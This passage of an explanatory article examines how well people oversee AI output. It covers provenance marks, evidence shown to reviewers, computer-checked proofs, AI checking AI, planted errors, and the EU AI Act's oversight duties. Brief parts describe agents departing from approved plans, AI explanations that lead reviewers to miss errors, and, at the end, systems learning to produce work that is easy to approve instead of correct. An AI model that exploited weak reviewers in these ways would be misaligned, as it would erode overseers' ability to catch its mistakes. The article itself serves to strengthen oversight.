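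A reporting button can catch mistakes in material that reaches many people, even if only a few of them read carefully. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) tested such a button for 15 months at a company where more than 14,000 employees received simulated phishing emails among their normal mail. Their reports quickly revealed new phishing campaigns, the workload was acceptable, and employees kept reporting throughout. If one reader in 1,000 checked an AI-written notice sent to 10,000 people, the sender could expect about ten reports of a mistake. A button helps much less with a document that goes to one manager.

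### Origin isn't truth

Provenance tools record where content came from. Content credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, are a signed record attached to a file. The record can list the camera or program that made the file and any later edits. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern hidden in the content itself.

Neither credentials nor watermarks can show that content is true. A genuine photo of a 2019 flood keeps its valid credentials when someone posts it as today's flood, and an AI-drawn evacuation map may be accurate. A missing mark also proves little about where content came from. A screenshot doesn't keep the original's credentials, and Communications of the ACM's *Is It Real, or Is It AI?* points out that people can run open models that add no watermark.

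Adoption has grown quickly. Google had reportedly marked more than 10 billion items with SynthID by 2025. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the total had passed 100 billion by May 2026 and that OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao were joining. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that people can now check for SynthID in Google Search, and that Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches C2PA credentials to new photos. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to add machine-readable marks to their generative AI's output, with four extra months for existing systems. It also requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose this, except private individuals acting for personal reasons.

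Social media platforms often fail to pass on information about whether content is AI-generated. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded content from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labeled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and often removed the signals afterward. In posts on sensitive subjects, the platforms had labeled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified.

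Partial labeling can make some false claims more believable. LeeYouk describes a study in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images but increased belief in those illustrated with human-made ones. Demoting a suspect post, which means showing it to fewer people, avoids this problem, and platforms report doing it far more often than labeling. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counts 19 million reported demotions of synthetic media and 1.4 million labels in an EU database, although the database doesn't show that the platforms acted because the content was synthetic.

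Provenance information may reduce the radiologist's doubts about her feed, but it won't help with her scans, because she already knows that an AI tool produced the reading and needs to know whether it is right.

### Passages or explanations?

Making reports shorter is an easy way to speed up checking. According to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), maintainers of one project complained that an AI tool turned a user's simple bug report into several paragraphs with false details. Stenberg prefers reports that open with a short paragraph written by a person. A project can enforce a word limit, though it can't easily verify who wrote that paragraph.

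Software can also show reviewers the relevant evidence directly. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and the rest had an AI-written explanation. The last two columns are calculated from the group averages.

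| Support | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 2% |

People given the AI explanation were fastest but missed far more errors than people given the full article (Cohen's d = 1.18). By the standard signal detection formulas, all three groups could tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well (sensitivity was between 1.8 and 2.0), but the explanation made people much less willing to call an answer wrong (the criterion was 1.15, compared with about 0.35 for the article).

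A company that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this problem. Accuracy was 86% with the article and 81% with the explanation. The difference was not significant because the explanation also stopped people from rejecting correct answers. The researchers had told the AI model to justify each answer, right or wrong, so a more neutral explanation might do less damage. For answers that combined several facts, accuracy was also highest with the full article, so reviewers should be able to open it when the passages are not enough.

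### A proof nobody has to read

Computer-checked proofs save the most reading. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Groups describe symmetry mathematically. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are building blocks for the other finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers.

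According to EMS Magazine (2026), the human proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages across about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. One person reading a page an hour would take about eight working years to read 15,000 pages. Axiom's AI agents completed the formal version in 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

Nobody has to follow every step of the formal proof, because the computer checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions. But someone does have to confirm that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend, or the proof may be of the wrong theorem. If the definition of the list accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivial and the computer would still accept the proof.

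This kind of gap is easy to leave. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, mathematicians note that an earlier formal statement of the classification included only the claim that every finite simple group is on the list. It omitted the converse, that every group on the list is simple. A mathematician could spot the omission by comparing the statement with a textbook, but not by checking the proof's steps.

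Longer definitions leave more for people to check. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's AI agents have also formalized, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Checking that statement takes a minute. The classification of finite simple groups needs exact definitions of several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, so a specialist may need days to check it. Anthropic explains that the hard part for people used to be writing out every step that a human proof skips, which AI can now do.

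Office work rarely has such an exact goal. For example, a bank could prove that its software never lets a balance fall below zero, but later realize that the software should allow overdrafts.

### When one AI checks another

Where formal proof is not possible, a company can have a second AI system check the first one's work. However, both systems may make the same mistakes, perhaps because they were trained on similar data or relied on the same false source.

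Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors and an AI checker catches 90% of the errors it can recognize. If it can recognize all 50, five remain. If it shares a blind spot with the first system and cannot recognize 20 of them, 23 remain. A human reviewer who catches 71% of errors unaided would miss about 14 of the original 50. If she relaxes as much as the British mammogram readers did when their AI found nothing, she catches only 39% of the remaining 23 and misses 14. Almost as many errors then get through as if she had worked alone, even though the checker caught 27.

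People's mistakes can also overlap with an AI checker's. Anthropic's testers were nearly three times as likely to refuse a dangerous command that its classifier caught as one that it missed. A check that works differently, such as searching a database for each cited case, is less likely to miss the same errors than a second chatbot reading the same text.

### Breaks, rotation and planted errors

A break restored the accuracy of Mackworth's clock-watchers, and EU aviation security rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images. But idle breaks use time that could go to a second check. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors when fresh and 72% when tired. Two people who alternate between watching and resting catch 80%. If both watch all the time, the first catches 72%, and the pair catches more than 80% if the second finds at least 29% of what the first misses.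 Rotation makes more sense when the person off watch has other useful work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between doing a task with AI and doing it without, which would also help them keep their skills.

Airports also use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in AI output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

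Planted errors let a company estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted errors and also find 12 real ones, the best guess is that there were 12/0.8 = 15 real errors, so three got through. Ten planted errors are too few for a reliable estimate, because the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 44% to 97%, which means there could have been from 12 to 27 real errors. With 100 planted errors and 80 caught, the range narrows to between 14 and 17. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The company must remove every planted error afterward.

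Planting errors may also help reviewers stay alert, since it makes errors more common and gives reviewers feedback. In Wolfe's search experiments, that combination reduced misses but raised false alarms. Training reviewers on each error they miss may not help, though. *Phishing in Organizations* also tested the common practice of showing training material to employees who fall for a simulated phishing email. The training did not make them more resistant, and could even make them more susceptible.

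Companies can watch for other signs of inattention, such as reviews getting faster while approvals stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know the company measures their speed may keep the window open longer without reading anything.

### Thinking first, and reviewing whole plans

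A hospital could require a radiologist to record her own reading of a scan before seeing the AI's. She then can't anchor on its answer, and the hospital gets a record of how well she reads unaided. But if reading a scan from scratch takes five minutes and checking the AI's reading takes two, doing this for every scan cancels the time saved. Doing it for a random tenth of scans raises the average only from 2 minutes to 2.3. That would give her some practice at reading unaided, but she could still anchor on the AI's answer for the other scans.

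Mitchell and colleagues also recommend asking reviewers questions at important moments, such as what evidence would change their minds. They give no effect sizes for these questions and cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Asking people to approve each action is not enough alone, since participants in Yan's experiment still let through many of the excessive actions.

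Reviewing a whole plan or a finished batch gives people something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, though not necessarily because the plans are harmful. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a guarantee of what the agent will do. Agents can depart from an approved plan, so software should stop them when they do. Batch review comes too late for payments and deletions, which need approval beforehand.

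### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The design must also ensure that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is weak protection, since physicians trained in AI in Pakistan still scored worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors.

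These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The later date probably applies to the radiologist's scan tool.

The Act sets no minimum for the number of overseers, the time spent on each case or the detection rate. Under Article 26, organizations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act does not define "support", though a court might decide that it includes enough time. The closest the Act comes to a staffing rule is for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must separately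 confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border control.

A hospital could therefore appoint a well-trained radiologist, give her a stop button and send her more scans than she can read carefully. Aviation's 20-minute limit shows that lawmakers can write more specific rules. Requiring reviewers to catch a set share of planted errors would address the problem more directly, but companies could plant easy ones, so an outside body would have to choose the errors.

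### Should companies drop reviews that don't work?

Some reviews are human oversight in name only. Anthropic's testers, for example, added almost nothing to what the company's classifier caught. The case for dropping such a review is that it takes up people's time and makes everyone else feel safe. It can also leave reviewers to take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

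A poor check can still be worth making if it is cheap. If one output in 200 is wrong, and a glance at each output costs eight cents and catches 5% of errors, the check pays for itself when an error would cost more than $320. But a little false reassurance can cancel the benefit. If the AI system's developer relies on the human check and lets the error rate rise from 0.5% to 0.53%, more errors get through than if there were no check and the rate had stayed at 0.5%.

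Defenders of human review reply that somebody must be accountable and that people lose skills they don't use. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but not to keep a review that fails. Radiologists can exercise their skill by reading some scans without AI, which clicking "approve" doesn't let them do. A hospital can hold someone accountable for choosing the tool, testing it and deciding when to switch it off, without pretending that this person examined every reading. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not benefit when the output passes.

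Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want, saying this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also point out that developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. If careless approvals count as success, the systems may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, whether or not it is right. A company that retains a nominal review should at least keep the resulting approvals out of the training data.
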